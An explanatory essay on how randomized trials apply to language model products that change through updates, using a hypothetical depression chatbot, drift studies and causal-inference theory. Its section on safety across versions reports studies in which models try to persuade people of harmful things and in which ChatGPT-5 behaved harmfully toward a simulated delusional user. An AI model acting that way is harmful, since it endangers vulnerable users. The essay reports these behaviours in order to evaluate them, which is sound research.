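# What randomized trials can and cannot establish about a continually updated language model

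## What a randomized trial measures, and which parts of a language model product can change

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by chance to a treatment or an alternative, so that they can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment. Medicine has used such trials regularly for more than 75 years, mostly on treatments that change slowly or not at all. In the last few years, researchers have also begun testing products that depend on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and write replies to what a person types. These products change often. A company can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or tighten its filters in an afternoon, so the product that participants used may no longer exist by the time a journal publishes the trial.

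Suppose a small firm, the app company, sells a chatbot for adults with depression. It rents the underlying foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build products, from a much larger firm, the model developer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, described this arrangement in a 2024 discussion paper for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*. According to the paper, the firm that builds an application usually does not develop the model, and may have little view into it and very limited control over it. Under the FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, the maker of a medical device is still responsible for the device's performance.

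### A trial of the depression chatbot

Suppose the app company recruits 300 adults with depression. A random number generator assigns 150 to the chatbot and 150 to a waiting list for eight weeks. The waiting list is the comparator, which is what the control group receives. The primary outcome, which the researchers name in advance as the main test of the product, is the drop in each patient's score on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Scores fall by an average of 5 points in the chatbot group and 2 points in the waiting-list group, so the estimated effect is 3 points.

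What those 3 points mean depends on the trial's design. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) goes through the design choices one by one. CONSORT is a checklist for reporting trials that many medical journals endorse. Whoever enrolls patients must not know which group the next patient will join, or they may steer sicker patients into one group. Reported effects have been larger in trials where the assignment sequence was poorly hidden, or where the method of hiding it was unclear, than in trials where it was hidden well. The comparator matters too. The same chatbot might come out only a point ahead of a sham app, which looks similar but lacks the active content. Researchers also have to keep the primary outcome they named in the protocol. In one comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, 62% of the published reports had changed, added or dropped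 at least one primary outcome.

Blinding means keeping the assignment secret from people who might behave or answer differently if they knew it. It isn't possible here, because patients on a waiting list know they are waiting. Patients also fill in the PHQ-9 themselves, so there is no independent assessor to blind. Some of the 3 points may come from patients' pleasure at getting the app.

The researchers then compare the groups as randomly assigned, including patients who opened the chatbot once and never returned. Leaving those patients out would undo the randomization, since people who quit differ from people who stay. The trial therefore estimates the effect of being offered the chatbot, which is usually smaller than the effect on people who use it daily. If individual changes in score have a standard deviation of 6 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 4.4. Intervals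 from this procedure contain the true value in about 95 of 100 similar trials. They account for chance variation, but not for the possibility that the app company will be selling a different chatbot next spring.

### The treatment effect

To define what the trial estimates, statisticians give each person two potential outcomes. For patient i, Yᵢ(1) is the drop in score if the trial offers the chatbot, and Yᵢ(0) is the drop if the patient goes on the waiting list. The effect on that patient is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe it, because each patient lives through only one of the two. The treatment effect is the average over all n patients:

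τ = (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

Half of the numbers in this sum are missing, but random assignment lets us estimate it without them. Every patient has the same chance of being assigned to the chatbot group, so that group is a random sample of the 300. Its average drop is an unbiased estimate of the average Yᵢ(1) across everyone, including the people who waited. The waiting-list group's average drop is likewise an unbiased estimate of the average Yᵢ(0). The difference between the two group averages is therefore correct on average over all the assignments that the random number generator could have produced. Jerzy Neyman proved this in 1923. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) presents the proof without any theory of depression, using only random assignment and the condition that one patient's outcome does not depend on another patient's group.

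In *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Peng Ding simulates what happens when treatment is not assigned at random. The simulation has 500 patients and a treatment that harms them by about half a point on average. A "perfect doctor", who knows the effect on each individual, treats only the patients whom the treatment will not hurt. The treated patients then come out 2.17 points ahead of the untreated. When a doctor flips a coin instead, the treated patients come out 0.55 points behind, which is close to the true effect. Loyal users of a chatbot resemble the perfect doctor's patients because they have selected themselves, and comparing them with people who gave up would make the product look better than it is.

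The notation also depends on an implicit condition, which Ding states as a requirement that there be "no other versions of the treatment". The 1 in Yᵢ(1) has to refer to a single treatment, or to versions whose differences don't affect the outcome. He mentions that college education may not meet this condition, since the type of college and the choice of major may both affect income, and a chatbot can fail to meet it in more ways.

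### The parts of the product

A patient sees one chatbot, but a commercial product may surround its language model with other components, including hidden instructions, filters, web search, knowledge bases and customization for each user (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*). A version is one exact configuration of the model and everything around it. An update is any change to that configuration, whoever makes it and whether or not anyone announces it.

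| Part of the depression chatbot | Who can change it | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers that the model learned in training | The model developer; the app company, by choosing another model or training this one further | Training takes weeks or months, the switch takes moments | The app company, if it requests models by date; patients, only through the feel of the replies |
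| System prompt: standing instructions that precede the patient's words | The app company | Minutes | Nobody outside the app company |
| Retrieval sources: documents that the product looks up before it replies | The app company; on the open web, anyone who edits a page | Minutes, or continuously | Hardly anyone, unless the product shows its sources |
| Tools: other software that the model can call, such as a crisis-line directory | The app company and the tool's operator | Days | Patients, when a tool fails |
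| Safety filters: checks that block or replace messages | Both companies | Minutes to days | Patients whose messages trigger them |
| Sampling settings: how much chance enters the choice of words | The app company, within the developer's limits | Minutes | Hardly anyone |
| Memory: notes on earlier conversations that the product feeds back to the model | Each patient, by talking; the app company, by changing what it keeps | Every conversation | The patient, in part |
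| Interface: screens, reminders, voice | The app company | Days | Patients, at once |

How easily people notice a change is a poor guide to how much it matters. Patients will remark on a new color scheme the same day. A new sentence in the system prompt telling the model to keep replies short could lead it to list tips instead of taking time to explore someone's week. Michaelov and colleagues cite many studies that found language models extremely sensitive to small differences in their prompts. University researchers running the trial for the app company would learn of the new sentence only if they had arranged to.

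If the model developer tightens its filter on talk of self-harm, the change may determine what help the chatbot offers the few patients who mention suicide. Most other conversations go on as before, so the average PHQ-9 score may hardly change. A trial with 150 people in the chatbot group has little power to detect an effect on so few patients.

Memory is hard to classify in this scheme. The chatbot keeps notes on each patient, so after a week no two patients are using quite the same chatbot, as the app company intended. It seems sensible to count the rules for memory as part of the version and the notes as part of each patient's course of treatment, like a therapist's case notes.

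### Pinned versions and names that move

Developers sell models under names, and one name can refer to different models at different times. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had three releases, dated May, August and November 2024. An app company that requests the plain name gets whichever model the developer currently assigns to that name, so its chatbot may change overnight without the company doing anything. If the company requests a release by date, it gets a pinned version, which the developer promises not to alter while that version is on offer.

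Developers retire old releases, and the app company then has to move its patients to another model. Even while a release is available, the same weights can behave differently after a change in hardware, supporting software or quantization (storing weights at lower precision to save computing). Developers rarely disclose such details. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider of closed models that lets customers choose the exact version, commits to lasting access and gives trustworthy assurances of both. Their demanding standard is meant for science that others can replicate years later. For an eight-week trial, a dated release is still far better protection than a name whose underlying model can change. The app company could go further and run an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody may download, on its own machines, which fixes the model by definition. Either way, pinning covers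 only one row of the table, and the trial team has to freeze the others itself.

Readers of a trial often cannot tell whether anyone changed the product while the trial was running. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) extended CONSORT to AI. Under the extension, researchers should state which version they used, whether earlier supporting studies used the same one, and whether it changed during the trial. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) found that only about 20% of 65 trials of AI of all kinds reported the version. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly low rate for generative AI. Of 74 medical trial reports,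 17 (23%) covered the version in full and 20 (27%) gave the system prompt. The scoring was strict, since a report had to answer every part of the question, and all but two reports named at least the model family.

A family name such as "GPT-4" does little to identify a model, though, because it covers several releases that perform differently. The same release can also behave differently on a public website, where the developer may add hidden instructions or web browsing, than through the programming interface that app companies use. Ko and colleagues add that even the most precise version label cannot identify a product that combines a model with a local document collection and its own instructions.

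### Different replies from the same version

Two patients who type the same sentence to the same version will usually get different replies. A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software typically draws one at random. A setting called temperature governs how often it draws an unlikely fragment. Providers allow some control over such settings, but according to Michaelov and colleagues, closed models do not offer fully deterministic output.

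Ko and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers submitted each of four emergency medicine cases to GPT-4o 250 times at five temperature settings. With physical examination data, the leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time at temperature 0 and 89.4% of the time at temperature 1. The average number of distinct diagnoses across the repetitions rose from 4.5 to 26.25. Differences among runs at the same temperature are random variation within a version, but changing the temperature is an update, even though the weights stay the same.

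Random variation in a chatbot's replies is easy to confuse with the effect of an update. If a fixed version of the depression chatbot gives a poor reply to a certain message 2% of the time, a tester who sends the message 100 times has a 13% chance of seeing no poor replies and about a one in three chance of seeing three or more. Seeing none in March and three in April therefore doesn't prove that an update changed the chatbot. Showing that the underlying rate has changed requires comparing many runs from before the update with many from after it.

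Random variation is a minor problem for a trial. It makes patients' outcomes more scattered and widens the confidence interval, but recruiting more patients narrows the interval again. An update can change the average effect itself. Recruiting more patients then only gives a more precise estimate for a mixture of product versions, or for a version that is no longer available.

### The contrast with a drug

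A drug has a specification that researchers can report and a laboratory can check. Hopewell and colleagues' examples of good reporting include an antimalarial trial that gave the content of each tablet to the milligram, the manufacturer, and the number of tablets per dose. In another example, a niacin trial, the researchers tested the 500 mg caplets in a laboratory to confirm their contents. A chemist could repeat that test on a caplet from this year's stock to check whether patients are still getting the treatment used in the trial. No outsider can run an equivalent test on a closed language model, and the app company mostly cannot either.

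Depression research has long tested treatments that are less uniform than caplets. Psychotherapy varies with the therapist and the patient, so Hopewell and colleagues want trial reports to describe the sessions' content, the therapists' background and how closely they followed the plan. In that respect, the chatbot is more like therapy than niacin. But updating its weights is like replacing every patient's therapist on the same day, whereas therapists leave a clinic one at a time and their replacements can train from the same manual.

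Suppose the trial of the depression chatbot finds a 3-point effect, and a year later the model developer retires the release that the 150 patients talked to. The app company switches to the successor, adjusts the system prompt for it, and leaves the trial result on its website. New patients now download a product that no randomized trial has tested. It may help them more than the old one did, or less, or it may help most of them but fail the few in danger. Which of the trial's conclusions still apply to the new product?

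## How much behavior shifts between versions, and how old the trial evidence is

If successive versions of a language model behaved almost identically, the app company could fairly keep its trial result on its website. Researchers have checked this by giving an older and a newer version the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Differences in what the versions write or decide can show that the new one is a different product, but not whether people with depression do better or worse with it.

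### The same inputs, two versions

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models each grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer version of a model, the average score differed by more than chance would explain.

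| Older and newer version | Change in average score (points out of 1,000) | Change in agreement with human graders (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

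The updates did not all shift scores in the same direction, even within one product line. Sonnet graded more generously by 45 points, then more harshly by 133. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two school years would have seen scores drop by about 13% of the scale even if its students wrote equally well in both years. By contrast, changing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved each model's average by at most 9 points.

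Sunkavalli had predicted that scores would shift while agreement with human graders stayed the same, so a school monitoring only agreement would miss the update. Sunkavalli checked this with an equivalence test, which a pair passes only if the data show that the difference in agreement is smaller than a chosen bound. The bound was 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. None of the five pairs passed. Failing the test doesn't prove that agreement changed, and for Llama the data don't settle whether it did. In the other four pairs the interval for the difference excludes zero, so agreement did change, improving in two and worsening in two. Sunkavalli reached all the models through one hosting platform, so a shift may come from new weights, the software that runs them, or both.

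A change in how harshly a model grades matters most when someone acts on a threshold. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and rate them from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share that Claude Opus rated 3 or 4 fell by 52 percentage points between version 4.6, released in February 2026, and version 5.5, released in September. Between two Gemini versions, it fell by 53 points on 60 papers. No paper moved up. When Guo reran either Opus version on about two dozen papers, only one paper crossed the threshold between 2 and 3.

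The two Opus versions still ranked 57 papers in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates were 44 percentage points apart. The depression chatbot could change in the same way. If it displays a crisis line whenever the model rates a message as dangerous enough, a new version might rank patients' messages in nearly the same order as the old one but show the crisis line to far fewer people.

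Shifts in behavior between versions first drew wide attention in 2023, when researchers compared the March and June releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that their accuracy at recognizing prime numbers differed by up to 60%, as Michaelov and colleagues recount. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the models' behavior had changed rather than their underlying capability, but added that a change in behavior can hurt users about as much as a change in capability.

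### Whether newer versions are safer

Updates often make models safer. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models try to persuade people of harmful things. Google's Gemini endpoints changed twice while the researchers were still designing the test. The latest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions on topics such as committing physical violence. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) also reports less concerning behavior from newer versions in mental health conversations, except for xAI's Grok.

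Other results point the opposite way. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT generations and found that the older GPT-4o scored highest for safe advice in every phase of the conversation. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analyzed 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A Gemini model rated the replies, and the share it rated high-risk rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2.

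That rise is hard to interpret because each version answered different questions from different people. If users came to trust ChatGPT with more serious symptoms over the years, the high-risk share could rise without any version being worse than the last. Nobody randomly assigned the conversations to versions, which is the same problem as with the loyal chatbot users.

The largest reversal happened under a single model name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how ChatGPT-5 responds to a simulated user with delusional ideas, and compared its results from October 2025 with another team's from August on the same 14 opening prompts. The ratio of harmful to helpful behavior was roughly ten to one in August and one to ten in October. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that both teams had requested the model by a name that the provider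 can reassign to an updated version. It also criticizes earlier drift studies, including *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, for not stating how small a change they could have detected, though this matters little for a reversal this large.

### The same pinned version a year later

Pinning a version should prevent such surprises. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) used fairness audits to test whether it does. In an audit, as in a trial, someone measures a system once and others rely on the result afterward. New York City, for instance, lets employers rely on a bias audit of their hiring software for up to a year.

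Facchini had language models act as a venture capital fund. Each model received a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then returned a decision on whether to invest and how much. Facchini kept the pitch fixed and varied the founder's gender, origin and university. The audit ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in all.

A year later, only one of the four models from the first round, a dated release of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name. Facchini sent it the same prompts. Its bonus for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, or from about €17,000 to €13,000, and a bonus of 0.30 standard deviations for French names had disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects indicates that the overall pattern changed (p = 0.005), but the evidence for a change in any single effect is weaker. Facchini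 used only 36 founder names, and none of the nine changes remains statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing when the analysis treats names, rather than individual calls, as the independent units. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, the elite bonus was 0.38, so the model's behavior does not change that much from one month to the next.

Facchini cannot say what caused the change. According to its documentation, OpenAI changes its infrastructure a few times a year, and these changes can alter a model's output. The code that requested the model in 2025 survives, but there is no record of which model OpenAI served.

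*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a second case that makes the finding more credible. The study used a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to update. During the study, one component of the measured bias halved while another did not change, and the model began refusing two questions on veterinary topics. The app company could watch for large changes of this kind during its trial by repeating a fixed set of test messages every week.

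Facchini compared the four original models with their successors. All 16 runs of the audit, across five providers and 13 months, favored founders from elite universities, but the pattern of effects differed between the original and its successor in all four pairs. The DeepSeek pair differed most. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the newer one 33 points more often. Among funded founders, however, the gap in amounts shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at amounts would have concluded that most of the bias had gone. The two OpenAI models ran on the same day, but in the other three pairs, including DeepSeek's, the measurements were a year apart, so other changes over that year may have contributed to the differences.

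To check that the elite bonus did not depend on one startup, Facchini also ran six models on six different pitches. The bonus appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of the other five models, the bonus was between 1.6 and 2.7 times as large for some pitches as for others. On this task, the direction of the effect was far more consistent across versions and pitches than its size.

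### What providers commit to

Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of the five model developers and of Together AI, the company that hosted the DeepSeek models.

| Provider | Minimum notice before retiring a generally available model | What happened to the audited models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice, shutdown due January 14, 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice, retired May 2026 |
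| Google | None stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months' notice, shut down June 2026 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: withdrawn from the access route that Facchini used, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: available until at least September 2027 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice stated in their policies. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. The policies are web pages that the companies can edit at any time, and none of the contracts guarantees a stable model or a fixed notice period. Anthropic makes the firmest promise about pinned models, but it doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

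A provider can also replace a model without retiring its name. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in its changelog, but nothing in the model's responses reveals it.

A randomized trial typically takes one to two years from design to publication, which is longer than any of these notice periods. Even if the app company chooses a current, pinned model and runs its trial without delays, the developer may shut that model down before the company publishes the results. Nobody could then test the old and new versions side by side. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) describes the same problem in language research, where nobody can rerun a published experiment once its model is shut down.

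### How old the models in medical studies are

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped the medical literature to see how far it trails the technology. It found 11,628 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 on PubMed, the main index of medical research. Only 84 (0.7%) were randomized trials.

Researchers calculated the evaluation lag, the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it, for each paper that named a model in its title or abstract. The average rose from 1.33 quarters at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters in the spring of 2026, or from about four months to eighteen. Some of that increase is automatic, since a released model gets one quarter older every quarter. If studies had kept testing the 2023 mix of models, the average lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. Moving to newer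 models offset about 56% of the drift.

Randomized trials test older models than most other research does. The median trial tested a model 21 months old, while the median preprint, posted before peer review, tested one three months old. Of the 58 trials that named a model in the title or abstract, 62% tested a model family its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints.

Half of those 58 trials also gave no version, access date or similar detail identifying the model tested. Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts, and a trial report may give the version in its methods section, so their conclusion that half of the randomized evidence cannot be tied to a particular model goes too far. Ko and colleagues found, however, that full reports are often incomplete too.

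### Why trials test old models

Bin Tareaf and colleagues infer that trials are out of date mainly because researchers choose old models, rather than because trials are slow. They count a model family as current if it had received a release in 2024 or later. Among papers on current families, trials lagged no further behind than other studies, with an estimated difference of 0.02 quarters. If they are right, the problem would be easier to fix, because choosing a newer model is easier than running a faster trial.

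The evidence for this is thin, because only 22 trials named a current family, and half of those named GPT-4. A bigger problem is that lag was measured from the family's most recent release at the time of publication, not from the release that participants used. Suppose the app company starts its trial in January 2025 with a model released two months earlier, and publishes in December 2026. If the developer released another model in the same family in October 2026, the measured lag is zero, even though the patients talked to a model that is now two years old. The measure can hardly detect slow trials in families still receiving releases.

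The figure for discontinued families has the opposite flaw. A team that picked the newest available model in early 2023 and published in 2025 would count as having tested a discontinued family if the developer issued that family's last release later in 2023. The lag in that case comes from the time between choosing a model and publishing. The map also treats "ChatGPT" and GPT-3.5 as one family, so a trial whose abstract says only "ChatGPT" may count as a test of an old model even if participants used a newer one. Researchers' choices probably explain part of the lag, given how many papers still name GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT. Measuring how much would require recording each trial's enrollment dates and the exact release its participants used.

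A smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), avoids one of these problems by measuring age from the release of the newest model generation or dated release that a study named, so later releases under the same name do not make the study look more current. It examined 40 studies of generative AI in medicine, education, coding and other fields, all of which appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age was 281 days overall, 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints.

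By the time they appeared, 35 of the 40 studies included at least one model family with a newer successor on the market. Only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. Iacono picked the studies for variety with help from ChatGPT, and no second person checked the selection, so the percentages are weak evidence about research in general. The gap between journals and preprints matches the one in the medical map, but there were exceptions. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 had tested only models at least 455 days old.

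### Which claims go out of date

A model's age alone is a poor predictor of how much its successor will differ. In Facchini's audit, GPT-4.1's elite bonus barely changed in five weeks, while Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations over the same period, under the same model name. The number of releases is no better a predictor. On a small set of papers, Guo found that Opus's acceptance rate rose from 46% to 54% with one new version and fell to 17% with the next.

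Iacono argues that particular claims go out of date, rather than whole papers. A ranking of the most accurate models may be wrong within weeks of a new release. A finding about whether patients trust a chatbot, or how nurses fit one into a shift, may hold for years, because it depends more on people than on the model. Most trial results probably fall in between. If patients improved because the chatbot got them to plan their days and carry out those plans, a successor that does the same may work about as well. But it may not if the improvement came from one version's patient questioning and the successor tends to give tips instead.

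The app company's trial result therefore still describes what the tested version did for those patients, even after the developer retires the model. But the present-tense claim that "our chatbot" lowers depression scores by 3 points goes out of date.

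## What a trial result means when the treatment has more than one version

The app company's claim that its chatbot lowers depression scores by 3 points assumes that the chatbot is a single treatment. The trial's notation makes the same assumption, since Yᵢ(1) is patient i's outcome with the chatbot. Researchers in causal inference have worked out what a trial estimates when a treatment has several versions. Their examples mostly involve surgeons and exercise habits, and although the same mathematics applies to software, the resulting averages are less useful for it.

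### The consistency assumption

Researchers can learn about potential outcomes only from the outcomes they record. The consistency assumption connects the two. If patient i received treatment a, the recorded outcome is that patient's potential outcome under a:

Yᵢ = Yᵢ(a) whenever Aᵢ = a

Here Aᵢ is the treatment that patient i received. According to *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025), researchers have viewed the statement as an axiom, a definition, a theorem and an assumption. It is ambiguous when one value of a covers more than one version of the treatment. Suppose a patient's score falls by 6 points on the chatbot's March version and would have fallen by only 2 on the June version. Then Yᵢ(1), the outcome with the chatbot, could refer to either result.

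VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, deal with this by adding a second label. They write Yᵢ(a, k) for the outcome of patient i under version k of treatment a. Consistency then requires only that the recorded outcome match the version the patient actually got, which is easy to accept. The demanding part is the condition that Ding stated in words, that versions not differ in any way that affects the outcome. It becomes a separate assumption, which VanderWeele had earlier named treatment variation irrelevance:

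Yᵢ(1, k) = Yᵢ(1, k′) for every patient i and every pair of versions k and k′

VanderWeele and Hernan note that versions of a treatment can have the same effect on one outcome but different effects on another. For instance, a change to the chatbot's self-harm filter may affect the safety of patients in danger but not PHQ-9 scores.

*Regression and Causality* (2020) points out that randomized trials are less prone to this problem than other studies because the protocol should say exactly how to deliver the treatment. But even naming a pinned model in the protocol doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will stay the same, given the changes Facchini measured in GPT-4.1.

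Researchers can define each version as its own treatment, but this leaves fewer patients per treatment and requires knowing which version each patient got. Users of closed models often don't know this. VanderWeele and Hernan therefore asked what the ordinary analysis estimates when researchers ignore versions.

### An average over versions

Their main example is surgery at a hospital where three surgeons operate, not all equally skilled. If chance decides who has surgery, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes still estimates a real causal effect. It compares what would happen if everyone had surgery, each from the surgeon who would have operated on them, with what would happen if nobody did. The researchers don't need to know who operated on whom. When the control condition has only one version, the effect is a weighted average:

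τ = Σ wₖ × τₖ

Here wₖ is the share of patients who would get version k if assigned to treatment, and τₖ is the average effect of version k on those patients. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) derives a related formula in which the weights also depend on patients' characteristics.

The result holds only if nothing influences both whether patients get the treatment and which version they get. Simple randomization ensures this, but a trial team can accidentally violate the condition. If an app company assigns half its patients to a chatbot in spring and two thirds in summer, and an update arrives in between, the enrollment date affects both whether patients get the chatbot and which version they get. The researchers would have to compare patients within each season before averaging the results.

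For surgery, the average effect across surgeons is often the number people need. Patients may have no say in who operates, and as VanderWeele and Hernan remark, the most competent surgeon couldn't perform every operation. Next year's patients will also face roughly the same mix of surgeons. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) states that when consistency holds only on average, the causal interpretation applies only where the distribution of versions equals the one in the analyzed sample. A company that has finished rolling out a software update never meets that condition, because every new patient gets the new version, whatever mix of versions the trial had.

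### An update halfway through a trial

Suppose the app company runs a larger trial, with 200 people offered the chatbot and 200 on a waiting list. Changes in score have a standard deviation of 8 points. The model developer updates the model halfway through the trial. The first version truly lowers scores by 4 points more than waiting does, and the second by 1 point more. For simplicity, assume that no one uses both versions.

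The pooled estimate centers on 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary across repeats of the trial, is 8 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.8. Each half of the trial has only 100 people per group, so the standard error for either version alone is 8 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 1.13. The researchers estimate the difference between the versions by subtracting one half's effect from the other's, and the standard error of that difference is √(1.13² + 1.13²) = 1.6.

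| What the researchers estimate | True value (points) | Standard error | Chance of a statistically significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the whole trial | 2.5 | 0.8 | 88% |
| Effect of the first version | 4 | 1.13 | 94% |
| Effect of the second version | 1 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Difference between the versions | 3 | 1.6 | 47% |

The trial will probably succeed, and the company will then sell a version that is 40% as effective as the pooled result suggests. If the estimate were exactly 2.5, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.9 to 4.1. That interval includes both true effects, but neither version has an effect of 2.5. If the researchers test for a difference between the halves, they are slightly more likely to miss it than to find it, and a careless researcher might then report that the update made no difference. The trial would need about 450 people per group to have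 an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The pooled estimate also depends on when the update arrived. If the update had arrived after three quarters of the patients had finished, the estimate would have centered on 3.25 points. If it had arrived after one quarter had finished, the estimate would have centered on 1.75 points, even though neither version had changed.

In a real trial, some patients would use both versions. If patients enroll steadily over 40 weeks and each uses the chatbot for eight, an update in the middle of enrollment arrives when about a fifth of them are partway through treatment. Their treatment is a sequence, such as five weeks of the old version and three of the new, and its effect need not equal the average of the two versions' effects weighted by time. Patients may keep up habits they learned from the old version, or lose trust when the chatbot's manner suddenly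 changes. Each version's weight in the trial result then depends on use as well as enrollment, because a patient who quits in week three, before the update, never uses the new version.

Sorting patients by enrollment date is safer than sorting them by the version they used most. Every patient has an enrollment date before treatment starts, including those on the waiting list. The version a patient used most depends on how long they kept using the chatbot, which depends partly on how well it worked for them. Sorting by that version would therefore undo the randomization, much like dropping the patients who quit.

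Even a clear difference between the halves wouldn't prove that the update caused it, because the trial randomized who got the chatbot but not which version they got. Patients in the second half might have enrolled in winter, or through a different advertisement. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) recounts VanderWeele's suggestion that different starting times be counted as versions of a treatment. The same chatbot started in June and in January could then be two treatments.

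*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) uses the term "version-drift confounding" for a worse case, in which a before-and-after study spans an unannounced update and the researchers mistake a difference between versions for an effect of their experiment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also lists updates during a study as a threat to internal validity, meaning the researchers' ability to attribute a difference to the treatment, and recommends pinning the version. That diagnosis doesn't quite fit a trial with a simultaneous waiting list, because offering people the chatbot did cause the 2.5-point difference. The problem is that "the chatbot" no longer refers to a single version after the update.

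The same guidelines include a template for stating a trial's result, with slots for the population, the kind of AI access, the effect and its interval, the outcome, the comparator and the period. An accurate entry for this trial would say that adults with depression who were offered a chatbot, half using its March version and half its June version, improved by 2.5 points more over eight weeks than those on a waiting list. This wording makes clear that the result may not hold for the version on sale in December.

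### Carrying an effect to new patients or a new comparator

To apply a result outside the trial, people have to assume that certain things stay the same. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out to state these assumptions, complaining that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The paper calls an effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population from the trial's results plus observations of that population, without another experiment.

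Their opening example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well at any given age in both cities, the effect in New York can be estimated by averaging the Los Angeles effects for each age group, weighted by New York's age distribution. The same method could predict the depression chatbot's effect at a new clinic. Suppose its 3-point effect in the trial averaged 4.5 points for the half of patients with moderate depression and 1.5 points for the half with mild depression. At a clinic where 80% of patients have mild depression and the rest have moderate depression, the predicted effect is 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.1 points.

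Reweighting by the wrong characteristic can create an error. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language proficiency, which in their example reflects age but has no effect on the outcome. The Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment if both cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers become proficient at a younger age, but not if New Yorkers are older. The data on treatment, outcome and language proficiency could look identical in both situations, so researchers need to know why the cities differ.

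Pearl and Bareinboim use selection diagrams to record where two populations might differ. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra marker points at any variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. Leaving out a marker means asserting that the mechanism is the same in both. If every variable has a marker, no experimental finding carries over from one population to the other.

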